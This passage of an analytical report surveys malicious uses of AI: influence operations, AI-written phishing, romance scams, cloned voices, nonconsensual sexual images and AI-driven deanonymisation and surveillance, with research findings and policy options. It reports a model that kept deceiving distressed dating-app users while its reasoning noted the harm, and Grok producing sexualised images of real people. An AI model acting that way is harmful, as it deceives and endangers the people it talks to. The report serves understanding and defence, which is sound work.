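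One case more closely resembled the persuasion experiments. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, and found that at least four of the operators worked for the media outlets of its political wing. The operators had Claude imitate a real activist's writing from about 8,400 of his posts, then hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know that AI was involved. Messages from someone you know can be unusually persuasive, so the experiments with strangers may understate the effect of this kind of deception. But it requires a suitable person to impersonate, so it is harder to repeat with millions of people.

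### The Breakout Scale

Anthropic rates each campaign on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far content has spread beyond the accounts that first posted it. The investigator Ben Nimmo devised the scale for the Brookings Institution in 2020.

| Category | How far the content has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | The Kenyan tweets |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without breaking out | The French news sites and the Malaysian platform |
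| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The Bangladeshi videos |
| Four | Mainstream media | Russian propaganda on a radio station in the Central African Republic |
| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people repeat it | A Russian front organisation in Latin America |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None of these cases |

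The low ratings of the commercial cases suggest that few real people read their large output. Most of the French agency's articles drew little visible response. The Malaysian operators' own software recorded millions of views, but the operators could order artificial views in whatever number they chose, and Anthropic received evidence of one request for a million on the sitting prime minister's account. Such figures may impress a client, but they are weak evidence of how much the public saw or responded.

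The scale measures where content appears, not how many people believe it. The Bangladeshi operator received a higher rating than the Malaysian platform because matching videos appeared on several channels across three services, but Anthropic found no evidence of a wider audience. The ratings may also understate what the campaigns could have achieved, since Anthropic interrupted some of them early. Anthropic found the widest genuine audiences where state media distributed the material through radio and television stations that people already used.

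OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes the Category Five campaign, in which Russian operators controlled a supposed research centre in Latin America and tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. It was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Yet the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) explains that local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, did much of the published research. An Iranian operation in the same OpenAI report placed almost 100 articles in the press under invented journalists' names. Both operations gained much of their reach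 from real people and outlets that passed the material on.

### Whether campaigns change outcomes

The sceptics' main argument predates all these cases. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that demand and distribution, not supply, limit misinformation. False stories are already plentiful and free, but the average internet user sees very few of them. A small group of active users, often strong partisans or people who distrust institutions, consumes most of them. These users can already find what they want, and producing more stories with AI doesn't give anyone more time to read them.

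They respond similarly to the fear that AI will improve propaganda, arguing that people could already make convincing fakes with Photoshop and that AI can improve honest journalism too. People see so much more reliable news than misinformation that, for misinformation to outweigh it, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news. Personalised messages still have to reach their targets, and AI does little to lower the cost of reaching them.

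The 2024 elections mostly went as the sceptics expected. An AI imitation of President Biden's voice told up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire not to vote, but the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI altered results in the elections it studied, Tech Policy Press reports. Old or miscaptioned pictures were a more common way to mislead people than AI-generated ones, according to Brookings. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, accept that the feared catastrophe did not happen but warn against treating this as proof of stability. The 2024 models were also weaker than those used in the later persuasion experiments.

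Simon, Altay and Mercier relied mostly on evidence from rich democracies with many competing news outlets, and say that AI might do more harm elsewhere. This limitation matters because the campaigns in Anthropic's report reached Kenya, Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of Congo. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) discusses the risks to democracy and development in Africa.

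Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that AI could help distribute messages as well as produce them. They are concerned about a "swarm", a group of AI personas that keep their identities over time, pursue a shared aim in different voices, adjust to people's reactions and need little supervision. Such personas could join a community, win followers and spread messages there, which might make a fringe opinion look like the majority view. People often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it, so someone who would ignore a thousand copies of one post may be persuaded by a thousand personas that seem independent.

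Schroeder and colleagues' main historical example partly supports the sceptics. During Russia's campaign on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the cost and slowness of human operators, which AI could overcome. They add that the campaign also aimed to spread distrust, so measuring opinions would miss part of its purpose. But the campaign may also have failed because it got little attention from undecided people, a problem automation does not solve. Schroeder and colleagues present the harms from swarms as conditional, and the fake networks in Anthropic's report had some of a swarm's features but did not reach many people.

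Political persuasion depends heavily on getting voters' attention. Suppose 10 million people vote in an election and the leading candidate is ahead by 50,000. A campaign would have to win over 25,000 of the leader's supporters to tie. If one conversation in a hundred changed a vote, that would take 2.5 million conversations. AI could hold these conversations at little cost, but the campaign would still have to find 2.5 million of its opponent's voters willing to discuss politics with a stranger for 15 minutes.

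Influence campaigns might reach people through chatbots they already use. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which publishes many duplicate articles that attract few human readers and seem intended for the programs that collect text to train language models. A campaign that changed a popular chatbot's answers would not need to attract its own audience. Someone evidently thinks this is worth trying, but the network's existence doesn't show that the method changes votes.

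Swarms could do harm without changing an election. They could harass a journalist or local politician until that person withdrew from public life, which requires reaching one person rather than millions. They could also make people suspect that any stranger online is a machine. Studies of votes would miss both effects. The evidence so far supports the sceptics on elections but is much less informative about intimidation and trust.

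### Takedowns and shared evidence

AI companies can sometimes ban a campaign's operators before they publish anything. Anthropic banned the accounts in all nine cases. It says it stopped the French network before the network could build an audience. But the agency had published almost 9,000 articles by then, so the network may have been failing anyway. Low engagement doesn't show that a ban worked unless there is a comparison with similar campaigns that nobody interrupted.

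Bans at one company have limits. The Bangladeshi operator went through 29 Claude accounts, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different AI models for different parts of their work. Companies therefore share indicators, such as web addresses and account names, that reveal an operation elsewhere. OpenAI's tip about a repeat offender led Anthropic to the Kenyan account, and a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group led it to the operation in the Central African Republic.

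Shared indicators can also link assets that look unrelated. Anthropic published an identifier that ties the 70 French-run news sites to a single hosting account, so a platform that discovers one site can look for the rest. This is good evidence that sharing helps investigators find campaigns, but it doesn't show how much sharing reduces the number of people who see the material. Measuring that would require platforms to publish what they removed and when.

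### Labels, disclosure and limits on accounts

Labelling a message as AI-written seems to do little to reduce its influence. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study cites research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* describes two experiments with 1,223 people who read a misleading AI-written article. An advance warning lowered their trust in AI-generated information generally but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. A disclaimer had no effect either. Correcting the false content afterwards reduced the article's influence, and combining a warning with a correction eliminated it.

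Corrections work better than labels but are harder to provide. Someone has to find the false story, establish the facts and reach the story's readers, while a platform can apply a label automatically. Labels may still be worth having because people have an interest in knowing whether they are talking to a machine. Vargiu and Nai expect future campaign rules to require disclosure of AI use and to limit political outreach by AI. But the voters in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew they were talking to a persuasive AI and still changed their views, so disclosure is unlikely to prevent persuasion.

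The effect of disclosure laws also depends on whom they can be enforced against. More than a dozen American states have adopted or considered bans on deceptive deepfakes close to an election, according to *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy*. These laws may restrain candidates and advertising firms, which courts can fine, but they will do little to deter an anonymous operator abroad.

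Provenance marks record where content came from, as attached data or a hidden pattern. They can help a news organisation prove that a video is its own. A covert operator has no reason to preserve such a mark or to choose a tool that adds one, so its absence proves nothing. Schroeder and colleagues place more hope in technical proof that a real person runs each account. They acknowledge that millions of people lack identity documents, that criminals can hijack verified accounts, and that dissidents need anonymity. They therefore suggest letting people verify themselves to a trusted body and then post without revealing their names. Nobody has yet shown how much this would reduce manipulation.

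Charging a small fee for each account would be simpler. At $1 a month, a network of a thousand accounts would cost $12,000 a year. This might deter the Bangladeshi operator but not a company with paying clients, and it would exclude people who can't afford it. Limits on how fast and how much an account can write have better experimental support, since slower, shorter replies reduced AI's effect by about 4 points in the 2026 study. These limits would not stop an operator from holding thousands of slow conversations at once, so platforms would also need to detect accounts under common control.

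Covert campaigns are getting harder to detect. Investigators noticed the French network partly because its sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. A swarm that varied its timing and wording would leave fewer traces, and a strict detector might flag a genuine protest movement as fake. Schroeder and colleagues want outside audits of these systems, partly because platforms profit from the activity figures that fake accounts inflate. They also propose targeting the market for influence by denying advertising revenue to manipulated content and ignoring fake engagement when ranking posts. These measures could make services like the Malaysian platform harder to sell, because clients would have less reason to pay for a million artificial views.

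## Fraud, impersonation and sexual images made without consent

Fraud is probably the most common malicious use of AI. A fraudster can profit from deceiving one person, whereas an influence campaign has to reach a great many people to change an election. Fraudsters still tell mostly the same stories, such as an unpaid invoice, a relative in trouble, or an online romantic partner with an investment tip. AI makes these stories easier to tell, in any language and sometimes in a voice the victim knows. AI image tools also let people make fake sexual pictures of someone to humiliate or blackmail them.

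### The price of a convincing email

Phishing means tricking someone by message into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) reported an early experiment in which 30 to 44% of participants clicked the link in emails written by a GPT model, compared with 69 to 79% for emails that skilled people had designed using psychological rules.

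AI had caught up with human experts by the time of a later experiment with 101 people. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54% clicked the link in fully automated emails, the same as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% in the control group. The AI tool also researched its targets, and 88% of its profiles were accurate. But each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between the AI and the experts.

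In a much larger trial, a human expert again did better than AI. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent test emails to 7,741 employees of a German university. The click rate was about 10% for emails that AI had personalised from public information and about 4% for generic ones. A security researcher who spent seven minutes on each email achieved 24%, though with only 100 recipients.

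The AI's advantage was its price of about three cents an email, or about 30 cents per click. If the researcher's time cost $30 an hour, each handwritten email would cost $3.50, or about $14 per click. Czybik and colleagues ran the models on their own machines, and a hosted chatbot's refusals would not have stopped a criminal who did the same.

These figures may overstate the benefit of personalisation. Everyone who received a personalised email had some public information online, but most recipients of generic emails had none. Of the few hundred generic-email recipients who did have some, roughly 6% clicked, so personalisation may have less than doubled the click rate. The university had also warned staff to expect test emails, which probably lowered all the rates, and had let the messages past its spam filter, which raised them.

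BIFOLD, a German research institute involved in the study, advises people to make their personal information harder to find, and employers to include personalised phishing messages in staff training. It also advises organisations to assume that some accounts will be compromised and to limit what an intruder can do with them. This last measure seems the most dependable because it still works after somebody has clicked on a phishing link.

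### Conversations that last for weeks

In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal befriends or courts someone online for weeks, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Crime syndicates run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where trafficked people do much of the messaging under threat of violence. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders, including trafficked workers and managers. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims or built their trust, largely by following scripts. A language model could do most of this work, and insiders said some syndicates already used AI for parts of it, including translation.

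Gressel and colleagues also had 22 people chat for a week with a human and an AI agent. The participants, who believed both were human, trusted the AI more and complied with its requests 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human. The experiment was small, and complying with a request in a study is very different from handing over one's savings. But the result suggests that syndicates could automate the longest part of the scam without losing victims. Automation might reduce the demand for forced labour, but it would also leave the police with fewer compounds to raid.

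Anthropic found that a Chinese studio had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas exchanged about 2.4 million messages with at least 25,000 people. Users who had used up their allowance had to pay to keep talking. The studio also recruited real people, roughly one for every three personas, to make video calls and reassure users who had doubts.

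Some users told the personas about serious illness or acute distress. In a few of these chats the model's written reasoning mentioned the harm, but its replies stayed in character. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service, and no single conversation revealed the payments or the deception. Similarly, Gressel and colleagues found that three widely used content filters flagged none of their romance-baiting conversations. A provider is more likely to notice such a scam by looking for patterns across thousands of conversations from one customer.

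### Cloned voices and generated faces

Most people cannot reliably recognise a cloned voice. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, played recordings to 604 people. Listeners thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time. When asked directly whether a voice was AI-generated, they recognised 61% of the clones but mistook 33% of the real voices for AI.

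AI-generated faces are somewhat easier to detect than AI-generated voices, at least for some image generators. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) tested 172 people aged 18 to 30 in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*. Participants classified 65.5% of faces and 54.0% of voices correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People who did well with faces did not reliably do well with voices, and their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had judged a voice correctly.

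Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) used a different generator in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*. Untrained people spotted only about 30% of the fake faces, and "super-recognisers", who have an exceptional ability to recognise faces, spotted 41%. About five minutes of training in spotting typical flaws helped both groups, but only the super-recognisers then did clearly better than chance. This training will lose its value as generators stop making those mistakes.

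Participants in most of these tests knew that some items were fake, but someone answering the phone has no such warning. On the other hand, most of the voices belonged to strangers, and *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that a clone may be less convincing to the real speaker's partner or close friends. Familiarity may not help with pictures, since *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* based its conclusion on images of celebrities.

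The best-known impersonation of company executives cost the engineering firm Arup about $25 million in early 2024. An employee in Hong Kong received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam until joining a video call with fakes of the officer and several colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

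### What the official loss figures include

The FBI began tracking AI separately in its report on internet crime in 2025. PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025* gives the losses in complaints that mentioned AI, which can be compared with the FBI's published totals.

| Type of fraud | All reported losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
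| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Posing as a boss or supplier by email | $3 billion | $30 million | 1% |
| Fake technical support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 1% |
| Romance and false friendship | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 4% |
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4% |

The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related only if the victim mentions AI. This misses every victim who did not realise that a letter or voice was AI-generated, so the true share is probably higher. But some of the complaints it counts may have involved little use of AI. Someone who lost money on a fake "AI trading" scheme, for example, might mention AI even if a person wrote every message. Calls that imitate a relative in an emergency are widely publicised, but they account for only a little over $5 million of the AI-related losses.

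British fraud figures do not isolate the role of AI. According to Payment Expert's *UK Finance* (2026), criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in 2025, 4% more than in 2024, while the number of cases rose by 11% to 4.06 million. The average loss per case fell by about 6%, to roughly £315. This is consistent with AI making small frauds more worthwhile, but other changes could have had the same effect. In City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*, UK Finance, the banks' trade body, blames AI for a "lower barrier for entry", but this is a judgement rather than a measurement. Europol's assessments likewise describe AI as helping online fraud without estimating its share of the losses.

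### Checking a payment and paying for mistakes

The cheapest defence against impersonation is to confirm an unusual request through a second channel, such as a call to a number already on file. Companies need to require this, because an employee who thinks the chief executive is waiting will find it hard to insist. In 2024 a Ferrari executive received calls from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive. He asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended to him, and the caller hung up. Families can agree on a similar question. Confirming through a second channel would probably have saved Arup the $25 million it lost, and this defence will keep working however good the fakes become.

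It does little for victims of romance-baiting, who believe they already know the person. In 2025 the FBI warned 3,780 people who seemed to be losing money to cryptocurrency investment scams, and 78% of them had not realised they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that these warnings saved $226 million.

Banks can also delay payments. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they reasonably suspect fraud. The delay gives the customer time to think and investigators time to act, though it may also hold up a legitimate house purchase. The money can often be stopped if someone acts quickly. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team tried to freeze $1.16 billion in fraudulent transfers and succeeded with 58% of it.

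British banks also have to reimburse most customers whom a fraudster has tricked into sending money. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for criminals among its own customers. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) says that victims got back 88% of the losses covered in the first year.

It is less clear whether the rule reduces fraud. *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026) describes an independent review that found a net benefit in the first year, including lower losses. But *UK fraud losses rise as AI scams drive new warnings* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that losses from this kind of fraud rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. The 2025 figure covers a different period from the review and includes payments outside the scheme, so criminals may have moved to payments the rule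 does not cover.

UK Finance wants the regulator Ofcom to impose stronger duties on social media companies. Banks would gain if others shared the cost, but the request is reasonable because about two-thirds of these frauds begin online. Those cases account for only about 30% of the money lost, so stricter duties on platforms would probably reduce the number of frauds more than the amount lost.

### Detection tools

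People are bad at detecting cloned voices. If one call in a thousand used a clone, someone as accurate as the listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study would wrongly suspect more than 500 genuine callers for every clone they caught. Software can do better on fakes like those it was trained on, but it often fails on new ones. On a standard measure of accuracy, open-source detectors scored 45 to 50% lower on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that had circulated online, than on older tests.

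Detection is more promising for some kinds of text. Heiding and colleagues (2023) found that language models were good at recognising phishing emails, and occasionally better than people. An email provider can use a model to hold back suspicious messages and let the user retrieve any that were wrongly held. A mistake does more harm when a bank refuses a real customer because software has flagged their voice as fake. Detectors are therefore more useful for deciding when to make a second check than for deciding who is genuine.

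### Sexual images of adults and children

Most sexual images made of people without their consent show women and girls. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* cites an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos, which use AI to imitate real people, are pornographic. The same figure appeared in a 2019 count, so it may not describe today's much larger supply. The article also says that 15% of British adults reported having seen deepfake pornography, and that the great majority of "nudify" apps, which make fake nudes from ordinary photographs, explicitly target women.

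A fake picture can harm victims much as a real one would, because classmates and employers may believe it and because its maker often wanted to degrade them. Some abusers use such images to control a partner. Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 and reported in 2025 that about one in 17 had been the subject of a fake nude. Blackmailers can now use fakes to threaten children who never sent anyone an intimate picture. The FBI received more than 75,000 complaints of sexual extortion in 2025, but it does not say how many involved AI.

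The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 3,440 AI-made videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. It can count only what its analysts see, but better searching is unlikely to explain so large a rise. The American National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, but that total doesn't measure how many new images people made, because most of the reports came from Amazon, which had been checking material collected to train AI models.

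Police also treat wholly AI-generated sexual images of children as a serious problem. In February 2025, Europol coordinated an operation in 19 countries that led to 25 arrests over such images. Investigators may also spend time trying to find and rescue a child who does not exist.

In late December 2025, users of X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of women, and sometimes children, into sexualised pictures. Grok posted many of them publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate includes pictures of people in swimwear, and the group could not tell how many images were made from photographs of real people. X first limited the tool to paying subscribers, then said it had blocked edits that put real people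 in revealing clothing. British and EU regulators opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

Software for making such images had been available for years, but Grok added to the risk by offering it free to a huge audience, on the same site where the victims' friends and colleagues would see the results. X could restrict the tool for everyone within weeks, which nobody can do with a model people have already downloaded.

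### Rules for image tools

Unlike most of the technology in this field, nudify apps have almost no legitimate use, so a ban would do little harm to honest users. The British government announced plans for a ban in December 2025. Enforcing a ban is difficult because many operators are anonymous or abroad. In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites, which had received more than 200 million visits in six months. App stores, advertising networks and payment companies can often act faster than courts by refusing to do business with the operators.

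General image generators have many good uses, so their developers have to block specific kinds of image and test whether the blocks work. Testing the block on sexual images of children has been legally risky, because a tester who produced one could be committing a crime. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised bodies carry out these tests.

### The Take It Down Act

The American Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required websites and apps that host users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

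An experiment from before the Take It Down Act shows why victims wanted the law. Researchers at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-made nude images on X and reported half as copyright violations and half as nudity without consent. X removed all 25 images in the first group within about a day, but had removed none in the second after three weeks. Copyright law gave the company a legal reason to act quickly, and the Act now provides one for intimate images. But it doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, grant or reject, so outsiders have little way to judge how well the removal duty has worked since May.

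Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that people can abuse the Act's removal procedure to suppress lawful speech. A false request could target a news photograph, satire or consensual pornography. The Act protects a platform that removes lawful material in good faith, but a platform that wrongly leaves an image up risks a penalty, so the safest choice is to remove anything in doubt. The Act gives the person who posted the material no right of appeal. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of this abuse, supported the criminal penalties but shared the concern about removals. President Trump added to that concern in March 2025 by telling Congress that he would use the law for himself.

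These objections count more against the lack of an appeal than against the 48-hour deadline. Victims need fast removal because copies spread within hours. Congress could keep the deadline but give the person who posted the material a prompt appeal and penalise knowingly false requests, as copyright law already does. Platforms would then usually restore a wrongly removed picture within days, though that could still be too late for a news story published just before an election.

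## Private surveillance and the exposure of individuals

AI can also harm people by exposing true things about them, such as who runs an anonymous account or where someone lives. Much of this information was already available. Data brokers, which collect and sell personal details, have long offered home addresses for a few dollars, and anyone could copy posts from a public forum. But someone had to read the material and work out which pieces concerned the same person. According to Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), the effort this took has protected people more than secrecy has.

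Researchers knew long before chatbots that a few facts can identify a person. About 87% of Americans have a unique combination of postcode, sex and date of birth. In the 2000s Arvind Narayanan and a colleague took anonymous film ratings that Netflix had released and matched them to reviews on a public website. Their method needed tables of ratings and dates, but a language model can work from ordinary writing.

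### Naming the person behind an account

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero et al., 2023) was an early test of whether language models could infer people's traits, rather than their names, from what they write online. Nine models read the comments of 520 Reddit users and inferred details such as age, income and place of birth. The best results matched the researchers' labels about 85% of the time, at a hundredth of the cost of human readers and 240 times as fast. One model placed a writer in Melbourne because of a passing complaint about a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre common there. The labels were careful guesses, so the 85% measures agreement with human readers, not necessarily accuracy.

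In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify people from their online accounts. They found 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn. After removing the links and other direct identifiers, they asked an agent with web search to name each person. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. If a human investigator took three hours per account at $50 an hour, checking 10,000 accounts would cost $1.5 million, compared with $10,000 to $40,000 for the agent.

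These users had not been hiding, so they were easier to identify than most anonymous writers. People who post more are also easier to identify. In a test on Reddit's film forums, Lermen and colleagues tried to match two sets of posts by each user. When they set the method so that 90% of its matches were correct, it identified 3% of the users who mentioned only one film in both sets, but 48% of those who mentioned ten or more.

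Most such tests guarantee that the person is somewhere in the pool of candidates. A real searcher has no such guarantee, and many of the names may then be wrong:

*share of names that are correct = πT ÷ (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)*

Here *π* is the share of accounts whose owner is in the pool. *T* is the chance of naming such an owner correctly, *M* is the chance of naming somebody else instead, and *F* is the chance of naming anyone when the owner is not in the pool. Suppose that *π* is 1%, *T* is 50%, *M* is 5% and *F* is 1%. Among 10,000 accounts, the searcher gets 50 correct names and 104 wrong ones, so about two-thirds of the people named are wrongly identified. A searcher can make fewer errors by requiring more confidence, but will then get fewer names. Lermen and colleagues calculated that, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method could find about 9% of the matches, with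 90% of its answers correct.

The newest test suggests that open-weight models are as good as hosted ones at identifying people. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) built 822 artificial interviews from facts about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit. The five best of 15 model set-ups named the person described in 47 to 48% of cases, and two of those five used open-weight models. Without web search, three open-weight models could name 15 to 28% from what they had learned in training.

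Wen and Li also tried to identify the participants in 1,250 real interviews about work, which Anthropic had published without names. They found matches they could verify for 43 of them, or 3.4%. They used a smaller model for this search and had no list of correct answers, so the figure may be too low. But 3.4% is probably closer to an ordinary person's exposure than the 48%, which comes from people with unusually public lives.

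### Working out where someone is

Anthropic tested whether models could locate 6,000 social media photographs from the image alone. The best model, Mythos Preview, had a median error of 37 km and placed 24% of the photos within 1 km. The top players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing locations from street views, have a median error of 151 km, though on different images. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had a median error of 385 km but still placed 17% of the photos within 1 km.

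The researchers also gave models a week of old Twitter posts by each of 1,697 people and asked where each person lived. The median error was about 20 km for the best model and 26 km for Kimi K3. At least one of six models came within 1 km of the apparent home of 135 people, or 8%. Most of these people had mentioned something specific, such as a street or a university dormitory, but 17 had given only indirect clues, such as dialect, local radio or sports teams. Anthropic judged another 23 of the matches to be mostly lucky guesses. It had restricted the models' searches to protect the users' privacy, so an unrestricted searcher might do better.

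A location estimate with an error of 20 km identifies a city but not a home address. In the hands of most private searchers, it becomes dangerous to the person they are looking for when they also have that person's name, because a data broker may then supply the address.

### Private actors and their clients

In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account whose operators were building a commercial platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Anthropic linked them to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor. The operators gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leaning. The platform also sorted diaspora users into supporters and opponents of the government, and produced Arabic briefings in the style of official reports.

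Anthropic stopped this work at the pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had used later stages against real targets. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described a brochure from leaked Colombian military files in which S2T offered to infiltrate private chat groups with fake accounts and then break into members' devices. The operators were building a stock of more than 255 fake accounts, which would fit such a plan.

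The hacktivist who attacked European political parties was not working for a client. This person's search tool combined stolen files with tens of millions of records from other leaks, including national health identifiers and data from justice systems. Old leaks are awkward to use because each has its own format for names and phone numbers. The tool reconciled these formats in a single directory. Cutting off the hacktivist's access to Claude could not remove records that had already been published.

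Operators linked to the exiled People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran collected material from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. These files could endanger the people in them if the Iranian government obtained them.

The Malian case is on the border between private and state surveillance, because a private individual built the system for Mali's state intelligence service. A single consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build Lakana 360, a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It could recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards, flag people who used encryption, and write a dossier on any phone number without requiring a warrant. The system runs on local models, and the ban on the consultant's account did not affect it.

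Anthropic says that state-aligned organisations ran nearly every operation in the surveillance part of its report. It suspects that contractors ran two of the Chinese operations, which further blurs the line between private and state work. The report is therefore strong evidence that governments use AI to watch dissidents, but weak evidence about private surveillance. It also doesn't show that private surveillance is rare. The hacktivist and the exiled group appear in other parts of the report, and a man who asks a chatbot a few questions about his former wife would probably not be notable enough to include.

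The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said AI was making state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target. Lower costs could make a bigger difference to private actors, because few private groups could have paid investigators to identify thousands of strangers, while governments could already afford to watch the dissidents who worried them most.

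### Stalking and domestic abuse

Partner violence affects about one in four women who have ever had a partner, according to *Same violence, different answer* (2026), and controlling partners increasingly monitor women through phones and online accounts. Even a small contribution from AI could therefore harm many people. In a country where a million people are stalked each year, AI that helped stalkers find 1% of their victims would expose 10,000 people.

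Nobody has measured how much chatbots contribute to stalking. McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026) examined how chatbots are changing violence against women and girls in *Invisible No More*. According to Swansea University's *Researchers at law school involved in a new report on AI chatbots*, they found that chatbots offer detailed, personalised guidance on stalking, which they think is likely to escalate offending. They also found a "shocking lack of research" on the subject. Their work shows that chatbots will help stalkers, but not how many stalkers ask for help or what they do with the answers.

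An abusive partner usually knows the victim's name and address already, so AI may help more with harassing the victim than with identifying them. In 2025, for example, a Massachusetts man admitted to a long stalking campaign in which he set up chatbots that impersonated a university professor he knew and gave strangers her home address.

Identification matters more for someone who has fled and started over under another name. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments into two sets at least a year apart and asked models to match them. The models linked about a third of the users to their own earlier comments, and 99% of the matches they made were correct. Someone in hiding would probably write more carefully than these users, who had no reason to disguise themselves.

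Stalking with AI also leaves few records. A victim rarely sees the abuser's searches, and the AI provider sees only a few questions that may look ordinary. Police who examine a suspect's phone could record whether the suspect used a chatbot to find or monitor the victim, which would be a simple way to start measuring the problem.

### Limits on data and on vendors

Limits on the sale of addresses could help protect people whatever tool a stalker uses. In 1999 a man paid an online investigation firm for the workplace address of Amy Boyer, a young woman in New Hampshire, and then killed her there. The state's supreme court later ruled that investigators must take reasonable care before selling such information. California has gone further with a law that lets residents ask every registered data broker to delete their data through a single request, and it told brokers to start processing these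 requests in August 2026. However, the law exempts public records, which can also contain addresses.

The European Union's data-protection law covers personal information even if someone has posted it publicly, so a company needs a legal basis to collect it. The law is hard to enforce against companies abroad. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Clearview AI, an American firm that had built a face-search service from billions of online photos, €30.5 million, after fines in other European countries had failed to change its conduct. The law also exempts purely personal activity, so it may not cover a stalker who keeps a file on someone for his own use, which leaves such cases to harassment laws.

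Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms detect automated copying and limit how fast anyone can collect user data. These measures would hinder mass identification more than the pursuit of one person. With a limit of 1,000 profiles a day, copying the 89,000 Hacker News accounts in one of their tests would take about three months, but a stalker can read one person's posts in an afternoon. Strict limits would also obstruct researchers who study the platforms.

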